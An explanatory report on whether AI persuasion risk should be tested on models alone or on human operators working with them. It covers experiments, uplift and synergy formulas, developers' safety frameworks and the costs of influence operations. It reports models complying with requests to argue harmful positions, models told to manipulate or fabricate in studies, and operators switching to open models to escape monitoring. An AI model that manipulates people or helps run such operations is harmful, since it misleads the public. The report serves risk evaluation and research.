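# Should AI persuasion risk be measured on models alone or on people working with them?

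## What persuasion risk is and what can be tested

AI persuasion risk is the risk that someone uses an AI model to shift the beliefs, attitudes or behaviour of many people in ways that harm them or the public. The worry is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can argue a case fluently and answer objections as they come. AI companies, government institutes and universities now run experiments to measure how persuasive these models are.

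In most of those experiments, someone on a survey website, paid perhaps £12 an hour, spends a quarter of an hour typing with a chatbot instructed to change their mind about a policy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this set-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to show that models out-persuade even champion debaters. In the influence campaigns that companies have caught, staff ask a chatbot for a batch of posts, choose some, and publish them through fake accounts. One Chinese campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Should a safety test resemble the experiments or these campaigns?

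Whether to test models alone or people working with them depends partly on where the risk comes from. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan suggest in *Can AI persuade us?* that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination with which people can deploy AI-written material, more than from how persuasive any single message is. A test in which one participant chats with a model can show how persuasive a message is, but it reveals much less about coordination.

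### Operations, operators and audiences

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as any attempt to sway a chosen audience's opinions by hidden or deceptive means. The message can be true and the sender can be anyone, so a ministry that spreads accurate news under the names of invented citizens is running an influence operation. In this report, the term also covers organised attempts to change a political outcome, such as an election result. An operator is a person who runs part of an influence operation, whatever tools they use, such as a writer, a translator or someone who manages forty accounts.

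Two quantities describe an operation's size: throughput, which is how much content a persuader produces in a given time, and reach, which is how many real people see or answer that content. A model can greatly raise throughput without raising reach, for example when the accounts posting the content have no followers. Of the four things Goldstein and colleagues say a propagandist needs, only a capable model is a property of the technology itself. The other three are reliable access to the model, a way to distribute its output, and an audience open to the message.

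Some operations don't try to change minds, and may instead aim to stir up people who already agree or to draw attention away from an awkward story. Such an operation could succeed completely without shifting opinion polls, which is a reason for caution about tests that measure only opinions.

### How a persuasion experiment works

The standard design compares people who had a persuasive conversation with similar people who did not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a treatment group, where a model argued for a set position over two to ten turns, or a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards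 everyone rated the statement again. The persuasion effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp).

Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the treatment group finishes at 52 and the control group at 42. The treatment group moved by 12 points, but the persuasion effect is 10 pp because the control group moved by 2 points without any persuasion. This drift may occur because people think harder about a question the second time they see it, or guess what the researcher hopes to see. In the 2026 experiments, control participants also chatted with a model, but about a non-political subject, to make the two groups' experiences as similar as possible.

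Random assignment lets the researcher attribute the remaining gap to the conversation, since in a large enough sample the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. It can still go wrong in practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists hazards specific to AI, including control participants who use a chatbot on their own and developers who update the model during the study.

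A researcher could skip the opening question and compare only the final ratings. Asking it makes the estimate more precise, because someone who starts at 90 will usually end near 90, and the analysis can remove that part of the variation. The traditional objection is that people stick to their first answer to look consistent. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reports six studies of the problem, which found a large gain in precision and little or no bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested this before-and-after design on six classic political science experiments and found that it shrinks measured effects slightly. Asking the opening question is therefore more likely to make published persuasion effects a little too low than too high.

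Persuasion studies use percentage points (pp) in two ways. When participants rate their views on a 0–100 scale, an effect of 10 pp is an average shift of ten points, which could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot. When researchers instead classify participants as supporters or non-supporters, an effect of 10 pp means ten more supporters per hundred participants. Only the second use gives a number of people, so the difference matters when estimating how many voters an effect represents.

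Both measures differ from asking raters how persuasive a text seems. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise developers' tests that relied on such impressions, because earlier research found that perceived and actual persuasiveness rarely go together.

### Uplift and synergy

Everything so far concerns a model that faces an audience by itself. When an operator works with a model towards a persuasive goal, the two form a human-AI team, and there are two ways to say how well the team does. Each compares it with something different:

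uplift = result(person + model) − result(person alone)

synergy = result(person + model) − the better of result(person alone) and result(model alone)

"Result" is whatever the test measures, such as the persuasion effect, the number of usable posts in an hour or the number of people reached. To fill in both formulas, a researcher needs to test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend these three groups as a minimum for dangerous tasks. They let the people working alone keep their search engines and other ordinary tools, so that the comparison shows what the model adds to the tools people already have.

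Vaccaro and colleagues express the two quantities as ratios rather than the differences used in the formulas above. Ratios allow comparison between tasks with different units, but the uplift becomes huge or infinite when the person alone achieves little or nothing. They treat an infinite ratio as a useful warning that the model has given someone an ability they lacked entirely. In persuasion, an amateur's effect may be a point or two, so a small error in the baseline would change the ratio greatly, and subtraction is safer.

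*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that leading organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways: for any gain in human performance from AI, for help to bad actors in particular, or, in OpenAI's case, for the difference between one model version and the next.

The two quantities can have opposite signs. In an invented example, a campaign worker chatting with voters on her own has a persuasion effect of 4 pp, and a model chatting with similar voters on its own has an effect of 12 pp. When the worker uses the model, she rewrites its replies in her own voice and cuts most of the figures, and their combined effect is 9 pp. That is 5 pp more than the worker achieves alone, but 3 pp less than the model does.

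- Uplift is 9 − 4 = 5 pp. The worker has more than doubled her effect.
- Synergy is 9 − 12 = −3 pp. The model would have done better without her.

Both statements are true because they compare the pair with different baselines. When the model is the stronger of the two, synergy equals uplift minus the model's lead over the person, here 5 − 8 = −3 pp. A weak persuader can therefore gain a great deal from a strong model while the pair still persuades less than the model alone. Testing only the model would have given 12 pp, which overestimates this pair's effect. The same test would have been an underestimate if the worker's judgement had raised the pair's result to 15 pp.

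Large reviews of human-AI work suggest that the pattern is common. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They report differences in standard deviations so that they can combine tasks scored in different ways. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.53 higher than people working alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. An earlier review by the same three researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and had similar results.

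It is uncertain how far this carries over to propaganda. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the model working alone, the tasks ranged widely, and results varied greatly between experiments. Teams did relatively better when the person and the model took separate parts of the job, and an office might well divide its work this way. There is little direct evidence from tests of harmful uses. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of what models add to people's ability to do harm, and all nine deal with weapons or hacking.

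Synergy can be positive or negative depending on which outcome is measured. For example, the campaign worker might make the model less persuasive per conversation, but the model might need her to open social media accounts because the platforms require a phone number and a face. She would then lower the effect per conversation but raise the number of people reached from zero.

### From reach to people moved

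A simple chain connects what happens in one conversation to what happens in a population:

people moved = people reached × share who engage × effect per engaged person × share of the effect that lasts

Chen and colleagues take the idea behind the chain from the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. They point out that most research on AI persuasion starts at acceptance. The "effect" in the chain has to be a change in the share of people who are supporters, because multiplying the size of an audience by an average shift on a scale does not give a number of people.

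Chen and colleagues' figures show how much it matters whether people engage with a chatbot at all. In their survey experiment, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by about 13 pp immediately and about 5 pp five weeks later. They then advertised on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar to people who would talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) got as far as writing two messages. If the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults, about 1.1 million would have the conversation and about 57,000 would still hold the new view after five weeks. Applying the 5 pp to all 130 million, without accounting for engagement, would give 6.5 million, more than a hundred times as many. Even the 57,000 may be too high, because it assumes that people who click on an advertisement are as easy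 to persuade as paid participants, which Chen and colleagues doubt.

A paid experiment with a model covers the chain unevenly:

| Link | What mainly sets it | Does a test of the model alone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | Accounts, followers, advertising money, platform rules | No. The researcher recruits the audience |
| Share who engage | Interest, trust, competition for attention | No. Participants accept payment to take part |
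| Effect per engaged person | The arguments, the issue, the listener | Yes |
| Share that lasts | Time, later conversations and news | Only if the researcher contacts participants again |

How much of a persuasive effect lasts depends heavily on when researchers measure it again. In their 2025 work, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, an initial effect of 12.9 percentage points had fallen to 1.9 points after a median of ten months.

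Because the links multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, but some vary more than others. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Model tests measure persuasiveness best, but if Tappin is right, it has less room than reach to differ between a failed operation and a successful one.

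The chain is only approximate. It treats the links as independent, but the people who choose to engage may be the easiest or the hardest to persuade. It also leaves out operations that aim to distract rather than persuade.

### Three answers

The disagreement is about the unit of evaluation, meaning the thing whose performance a test measures. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction for AI safety more broadly, dividing evaluation into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. For misinformation, evaluators would check whether a model produces falsehoods, whether people who see them believe them, and whether public knowledge suffers. These layers fit persuasion only loosely, because the person in the middle layer is often the one being misled, while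 this dispute is about the person using AI to mislead others.

Proposals for testing persuasion risk differ in what they test. One is to test the model alone by putting it in front of an audience, without an operator, and measuring how much it persuades them. Another is to test people and models together by giving operators the model and comparing their results with what the operators and the model each achieve alone. A third is to test the whole operation, including its accounts, websites, staff and money, by looking for results among the people it actually reached.

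## The case for testing the model alone

A company has to decide whether to release a model before any operator has used it. There is no influence operation to investigate yet, and nobody knows who the operators will be, but the company has the model to test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models. The paper concentrates on model behaviour because evaluators can observe it reliably in advance.

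Model tests are also easier to repeat. To test teams, an evaluator has to decide what kind of operators to use and recruit them. A student volunteer and a professional campaigner might get very different results from the same model. Without operators, the evaluator can write the instructions once and run them on every new release. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reruns on newer models a test of whether models agree to argue for harmful positions. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested made some attempts on plainly harmful topics. By February 2026, newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

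Tests of the model alone give results that a developer can act on. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused to promote them almost every time. A developer can train a model to refuse or add a standing instruction, but it cannot control an operator's staff or budget.

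The boldest argument is that operators may have nothing to add. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that models working unaided beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in conversation. The invented campaign worker described earlier cut a model's effect from 12 pp to 9 pp with her edits. If she cared only about changing minds, she would stop editing and keep the effect at 12 pp. If synergy is zero or negative for every operator, one test of the model measures the ceiling for all of them.

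This argument holds only if synergy is zero or negative even for the most skilled operators, and if the outcome that matters is persuasion per conversation rather than reach.

### What makes a model persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues, show how much a large model-only test can reveal. To find out what makes a model persuasive, the researchers varied its size, the extra training it received, its instructions and the information it had about the listener.

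Larger models were more persuasive, but the effect of size was smaller than many people feared. On average, the persuasion effect rose by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's main training run. But among models that companies had refined with their own methods, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. That difference is larger than the gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Evaluators therefore can't infer a model's persuasiveness from its size, or assume that it stays the same when the model is updated under the same name.

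The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful method used a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a listener's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This added 2.3 pp to the 7.3 pp baseline effect of open models, but only about 0.6 pp to the effect of commercial ones. With this method, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

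The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven specific strategies. The best strategy was to supply as many facts and as much evidence as possible, which produced an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for the plain instruction. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories, both did worse than the plain instruction. Personalised political messages have been a worry for years, but telling the model about the listener added only 0.4 pp on average.

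The common factor seems to be the amount of information. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The claims also became less accurate as their number increased. A model, whose ratings the researchers validated against those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% when it was given other instructions.

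The persuasion doesn't appear to have depended on the claims being false. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly, but the public still hears them.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. It was 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate, almost twice the average share.

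These results complicate the idea of a model "alone", because someone had to choose the instructions, build the reply-picking system and decide what to tell the model about its listener. The researchers did this in the experiments, and the operator would do it in an influence operation. Defenders of model tests can accept this and have the evaluator act as the operator, trying many set-ups and reporting the most persuasive one. The 15.9 pp figure is roughly that kind of result. It is a better guide than the average to what a determined operator could achieve, provided the researchers thought of the set-ups operators would find.

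### Frontier models against campaign advertisements

An effect of 10 percentage points is hard to judge without knowing what existing methods achieve. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) therefore compares chatbots with real campaign advertisements. The first study, in August 2025, had 12,988 online participants and used four models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It measured opinions immediately afterwards and counted supporters rather than averaging ratings.

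Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second advertisement arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state college tuition, and others talked with a chatbot that argued the same case. Compared with a control group that watched an unrelated video, the advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. The least persuasive chatbot, Grok 4, still raised it by 18.8 points.

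The second issue was a $15 federal minimum wage, which the chatbots argued against. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers took an estimate of the advertisement's effect from an earlier study in a similar setting and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration comparison is more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned within one study.

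Neither comparison isolates the skill of the persuader. In the median conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, far more than anyone can say in a minute of video, and it could respond to what the participant wrote. Some of its lead may come from having more time and a better format. This may not matter to someone worried about misuse, since an operator who deploys a chatbot gets those advantages too.

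In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second study with 6,157 participants and mostly newer models. This time each chatbot argued against whatever the participant already believed. Half of the chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade, and half had the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments on 707 issues.

| Model | Both instructions (pp) | Plain (pp) | Fact-heavy (pp) |
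|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude models had the largest average effect in both studies and Grok 4 was at or near the bottom. Stable rankings like this make a benchmark useful. But in the columns on the right, GPT-5 was first with the plain instruction and last with the fact-heavy one. The margins of error are wide, so the exact order is uncertain, but the fact-heavy instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect while seeming to help Claude and Grok. An operator who tried both instructions would keep whichever worked better, so GPT-5's average of 15.6 pp probably understates the effect an operator could get after an afternoon of testing.

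To understand the difference, the researchers had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. GPT-5 with the plain instruction stood out for urging people to take concrete steps, such as calling a state representative. Shifts tended to be larger in conversations with more of this urging, but they were not detectably related to citing sources and numbers. These correlations may not be causal, because a chatbot may suggest action to people who are already changing their minds.

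Still, the result seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that information drives persuasion. The two projects used different models, and the benchmark covered two issues while the 2025 study covered 707, so the disagreement remains unresolved. If the best strategy changes between model generations, evaluators will need to repeat their tests often. Companies have already replaced the models used in both projects.

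### Replacing the listener with another model

An evaluator can cut costs further by leaving out human participants. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), describes a test in which ten models tried to reverse another model's opinions. The opinion-shift score is the average distance that the listening model's stated opinion moved in the intended direction. On the laboratory's scale, scores ranged from 2.69 for GPT-5.2 to 5.21 for Gemini 3 Pro. Any movement in the intended direction counted as a success, and the models succeeded in 82% to 99% of conversations.

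The laboratory also tested whether the models could change how other models voted. Success rates ranged from 65% for GPT-5.2 to 94% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8. Doubao had the lowest success rate at shifting opinions but the highest at shifting votes, so a single score for it would be misleading.

These scores may be a poor guide to how people respond. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their view, and that a simulated listener is only as informative as it is realistic. The Shanghai laboratory's proposed remedy was to train two listening models to resist persuasion, after which their opinions shifted 62% and 49% less. This might keep an AI assistant from being persuaded, but it does not protect voters. An earlier round of the laboratory's work did use human participants, on nine controversial topics, and found that more capable models tended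 to be more persuasive. Model-to-model scores are probably most useful as a cheap first check to decide which releases to test with people.

### How developers and regulators frame the risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its threshold for manipulation on what a model can do alone, but its thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks on how much a model helps people. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold is whether a model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that adds severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold for cyber attacks also refers to uplift. For manipulation, the threshold is whether the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, over the course of interactions with it.

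Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, and Google still calls it exploratory. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described it as covering "direct human-AI interactions". That description doesn't obviously cover an operator who asks the model for 500 posts and publishes them under invented names, because the audience never interacts with the model.

The test behind the threshold also measures the model alone. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues had people discuss public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison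 shows the effect of conversation beyond that of reading one-sided material. The operator's role is limited to the instruction that contains the hidden goal.

Participants could then act on their final view, including with money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, though the results differed by subject and country. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Counting these techniques in transcripts would be much cheaper for a developer than recruiting thousands of people, but this evidence suggests the count would be a poor substitute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assessed the company's newer model for harmful manipulation and included independent external testing.

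xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyber attacks, among the dangerous capabilities on which the company assesses its model. Akbulut and colleagues report that Meta's and Anthropic's published documents about their models also mention manipulation or related ideas.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it measures in its models. It now handles persuasion through usage policies and investigations, so it focuses on the people misusing its service. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, lists OpenAI's regular reports on these investigations among the company's strengths. But investigators can only study operations that have already begun using the model, so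 they can't help much in deciding whether to release it.

The EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban therefore covers how someone uses an AI system and what results. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, but it addresses companies that develop models. A developer who follows it has to judge from a model what harm other people might do with it. Experiments can't measure that harm directly because no ethics board would let researchers inflict it on participants, so Akbulut and colleagues instead measure small changes in belief and behaviour as an indicator.

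| Rule or test | What it concerns | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Google, weapons and cyber attacks | Help that the model gives an attacker | Person with a model |
| Google, manipulation | Changes in people who interact with the model | Model |
| Liu and colleagues, persuasion | Shifts in a listener, usually another model | Model |
| xAI, manipulation | A dangerous capability of the model | Model |
| OpenAI, influence operations | Misuse of the company's service | Actor |
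| EU AI Act | A harmful practice | Actor with an AI system |
| EU Code of Practice | Harm that a developer's model could enable | Model |

### What a score says about a user's gain

The main objection to all these model scores is that they don't measure what a real user gains. In the immigration experiment, the chatbots' effect was 20.3 pp. Someone with no other means of persuasion would gain that full amount, but a campaign that already had the video advertisement would gain 6.8 pp for each person it moved from the video to the chatbot.

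A model's score can also leave out the ability an operator wants to use. A model that argues badly in conversation may be excellent at translating posts or inventing biographies for fake accounts. The operator also doesn't have to use the version that the developer tested. The small Llama model in the 2025 experiments became a strong persuader only after the researchers added their system for picking replies. An evaluator could test that version too, but would first have to anticipate that someone would build it.

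Defenders reply that a score can be a good warning even if it doesn't estimate harm. Google uses its tests this way, setting alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level of capability. A model that crosses one gets a closer assessment, sometimes with outside experts. For this purpose, the score only has to rise as the danger rises. The Shanghai laboratory reasons similarly about hacking. Liu and colleagues describe one danger as AI helping a human attacker, but they measure it by having AI agents solve hacking puzzles with no human involved. They assume that what a model can do alone indicates what it can help a person do.

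The reply works better for high scores than for low ones. A model that can persuade a fifth of its listeners to change sides deserves attention whoever uses it, but one with a lower score might still let three people run an operation that used to need thirty. It is also unclear what score should count as the threshold for concern. If the threshold were "more persuasive than a campaign advertisement", all four companies' models would have met it on immigration in August 2025, and a developer would learn little from finding that the next release met it too. To choose a more useful threshold, the developer would need to know how much more an operator can accomplish with a model that scores 25 pp than with one that scores 20 pp.

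## The case for testing people and models together

Only a test that includes operators can show how much more they accomplish with a better model. The argument for such tests predates ChatGPT. Its supporters want companies to judge persuasion risk the way Google already judges weapons risks, by how much the model helps a person.

### People steering GPT-3

Before the public could use GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got access to test whether it could write disinformation. Their 2021 report, *Truth, Lies and Automation*, introduced the idea of a human-machine team because GPT-3 writes in response to a prompt that a person has written.

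GPT-3 needed more human help with some tasks than others. Given some tweets denying climate change, it wrote many more with little supervision. It was less reliable with longer pieces. When CSET had it write articles in the style of particular newspapers, a classifier matched only 52% of the New York Times imitations to the right paper. For messages meant to divide or persuade particular groups, the researchers wrote the prompts carefully and chose among the results.

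The researchers then tested some of those messages in a survey of the public, which had about 1,700 respondents according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). The messages argued for or against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. After people read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and the researchers selected, the share opposed to sanctions doubled. This result reflects the combined work of the model and the researchers, and it doesn't separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the selection.

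The researchers concluded that GPT-3 worked best with a skilled operator and editor, and that it would not replace everyone in an operation. They used the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation whose hundreds of staff interfered in the 2016 American election, as their comparison. In a passage quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), they imagined senior managers instructing a machine and picking its most promising output instead of supervising a team of writers. They also called their results a low-end estimate, because a real adversary would have more money and fewer scruples. Any team test that recruits volunteers could underestimate the risk for the same reason.

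CSET then worked with OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory on the 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. The report is a forecast rather than an experiment, and grew out of a two-day workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper text to bring in groups that could not previously afford an operation, and to make expensive tactics such as personalised messages affordable. They also expected operations to become harder to spot, since a model can reword a message each time and avoid the language mistakes a foreign writer would make.

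They were highly confident that propagandists would find models useful, but much less sure how. One of their open questions was when people without technical training would get easy-to-use tools. That happened in November 2022 with the release of ChatGPT, which increased the number of possible operators.

### The troll farm with a model

In *Assessing the risks and opportunities posed by AI-enhanced influence operations*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, Fredheim and Pamment (2025) expected the near-term threat to come from troll farms, where paid staff run fake accounts, once those staff had models to help them. They did not think bots with no people behind them were the immediate worry.

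Part of their reasoning was that fully automated posting makes mistakes in public. A bot that posts whatever the model returns will eventually post a refusal or a statement that it is an AI. In August 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, identified 37 sites that were using models to rewrite other outlets' articles. It found them because they had published the models' error messages. A staff member who glances at each post before publication would catch most of these mistakes.

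They also thought models would change whom a troll farm can hire. The Russian campaign of 2016 needed educated people who could write English like native speakers. If a model writes the English, the employer can choose staff for their loyalty.

### What the person and the model each supply

An influence operation has to choose its audience and message, write in language that audience will accept, discard weak drafts and publish the rest through accounts that look real. Models help with the writing, which used to be limited by the staff's languages, skill and time. People choose the targets, pick the best of many drafts, fix errors and supply the accounts.

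If any of these steps is missing, the operation fails, so what a model adds depends on what the operator already has. An operator with 500 established accounts but clumsy English could benefit greatly from even a mediocre model, because fluent English was all it lacked. A newcomer with the best model on the market but no accounts would get excellent posts that nobody reads. Ranking models by persuasiveness could therefore be a poor way to rank the harm they add.

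The argument is plausible, but its supporters disagree about who gains most. CSET's researchers emphasised the adept operator, which suggests that skilled teams benefit more. Fredheim and Pamment described a troll farm that could hire less skilled people than before, which suggests that unskilled operators benefit more. Both could be right if models make language skills less valuable and judgement about the audience more so. But an evaluator has to decide whether to recruit experienced campaigners or ordinary office workers, and neither work compared operators of different skill.

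It is also uncertain how much human selection helps. People can pick the most persuasive draft only if they can recognise it, and as Chen and colleagues pointed out, how persuasive a text seems is a poor guide to how well it persuades. An operator may catch obvious mistakes but still fail to identify the most persuasive draft. However, Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda* describes an experiment in which GPT-3 articles rivalled real propaganda after people had edited the prompts and selected the output. A model can also do the selecting, as a second model did in work by Hackenburg and colleagues.

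CSET researcher Ben Buchanan told Axios that operators can try many variants of a message and keep whatever catches on. This method relies less on anyone's taste, but it requires accounts with real readers, so this advantage too belongs mainly to established operations.

### What a post costs

Micah Musser, who worked on both CSET's report and the 2023 forecast, quantified part of the argument in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). The paper compares two ways of producing short social media posts. In one, a worker writes every post. In the other, the worker prompts a model, reads its drafts, perhaps edits them lightly, and approves or rejects each one.

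cost of a post written by hand = w / L

cost of a post written with the model = (w / (α × L) + IC) / p

Here w is the worker's hourly wage and L is the number of posts the worker can write per hour. The speed-up, α, is how many times faster the worker can prompt for and check a draft than write a post. IC is the price of running the model once, and p is the share of drafts that are usable, including those needing only a light edit. Dividing by p accounts for rejected drafts. If only one in four is usable, the operation pays for four drafts to get one post.

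In an invented example, a worker earns $6 an hour and writes 12 posts an hour, so a handwritten post costs 50 cents. She can check 60 of the model's drafts an hour, five times as fast as she writes, so each check costs 10 cents. Running the model adds a cent per draft, so every draft costs 11 cents, whether or not she uses it.

| Usable drafts | Drafts needed per post | Cost per post | Compared with 50 cents by hand |
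|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $1.10 | 120% dearer |
| 22% | 4.5 | 50 cents | The same |
| 25% | 4 | 44 cents | 12% cheaper |
| 50% | 2 | 22 cents | 56% cheaper |
| 75% | 1.3 | 15 cents | 71% cheaper |
| 100% | 1 | 11 cents | 78% cheaper |

At the break-even point, the two costs are equal and p = 1/α + (IC × L / w), which here is 0.20 + 0.02, or 22%. Because the model costs little compared with the worker's time, 1/α is usually a good approximation. A worker who checks five times as fast as she writes can discard almost four drafts in five and still break even.

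Even a perfect model leaves a cost of 11 cents, and 10 of those are wages, because someone still reads every post.

Nobody outside these operations knows the true values, so Musser used ranges. He took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press investigations of Russian troll farms. He varied the speed-up from 2 to 10 times and the price of running the model from 0.06 to 2.4 cents a post. He then drew 10,000 random combinations of these values and calculated the costs for each.

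On average, using the model saved money once at least 25% of its drafts were usable, with 95% of the estimates between 12% and 51%. The largest saving was about 70%, for a highly reliable model. In a campaign of ten million posts, a model with 75% usable drafts would save about $3 million, though the estimates ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some real campaigns have been that large. Musser estimated from Twitter's published data that the accounts linked to each of three countries, Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, had posted more than ten million tweets before the company removed them.

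Almost all the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from the speed-up, which also has the weakest evidence. Musser had to infer it from data on programmers using AI coding assistants. In one study, they accepted 25% of the suggestions and worked 6% faster overall, which implies they could review a suggestion about four times as fast as they could write the code. Checking a political post for tone, idiom and fit with a fake person's biography could be much quicker or much slower. Someone could improve the estimate by timing a few dozen people as they check drafts.

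### Bans and the choice of baseline

Musser also modeled whether AI companies can make misuse unprofitable by banning accounts. He assumed that each ban takes up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. If 75% of drafts are usable and the only alternative is writing by hand, the company would have to catch the operation on about 4% of its drafts before the language model stopped being worth using.

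But an operation can switch to an open model and run it on its own computers, where no company can monitor it. If the open model is 90% as reliable as the commercial one and more than half of each model's drafts are usable, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. In its summary of the 2023 forecast, OpenAI also expected propagandists to turn to open models if companies restricted their own.

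Evaluators usually measure uplift against a person working without the model, but a real operator who can't use the new model will probably use an older or open one. In the invented example, a new model with 75% usable drafts saves 35 cents a post compared with writing by hand, but only about one cent compared with an open model with 70%. A company deciding whether to release its next model needs something closer to the one-cent figure, because the 35 cents reflects what language models as a whole have done for propagandists.

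### What newer models have changed

Musser's prices are out of date. *Tailored Truths* (2025) reports that a whole debate between a model and a person cost less than half a cent, even for the most expensive kind, in which the model processed and wrote about 22,700 tokens (fragments of words). Musser allowed up to 2.4 cents for a 40-token post. If running the model cost nothing, the average break-even point across his ranges would drop from about 25% to about 20%.

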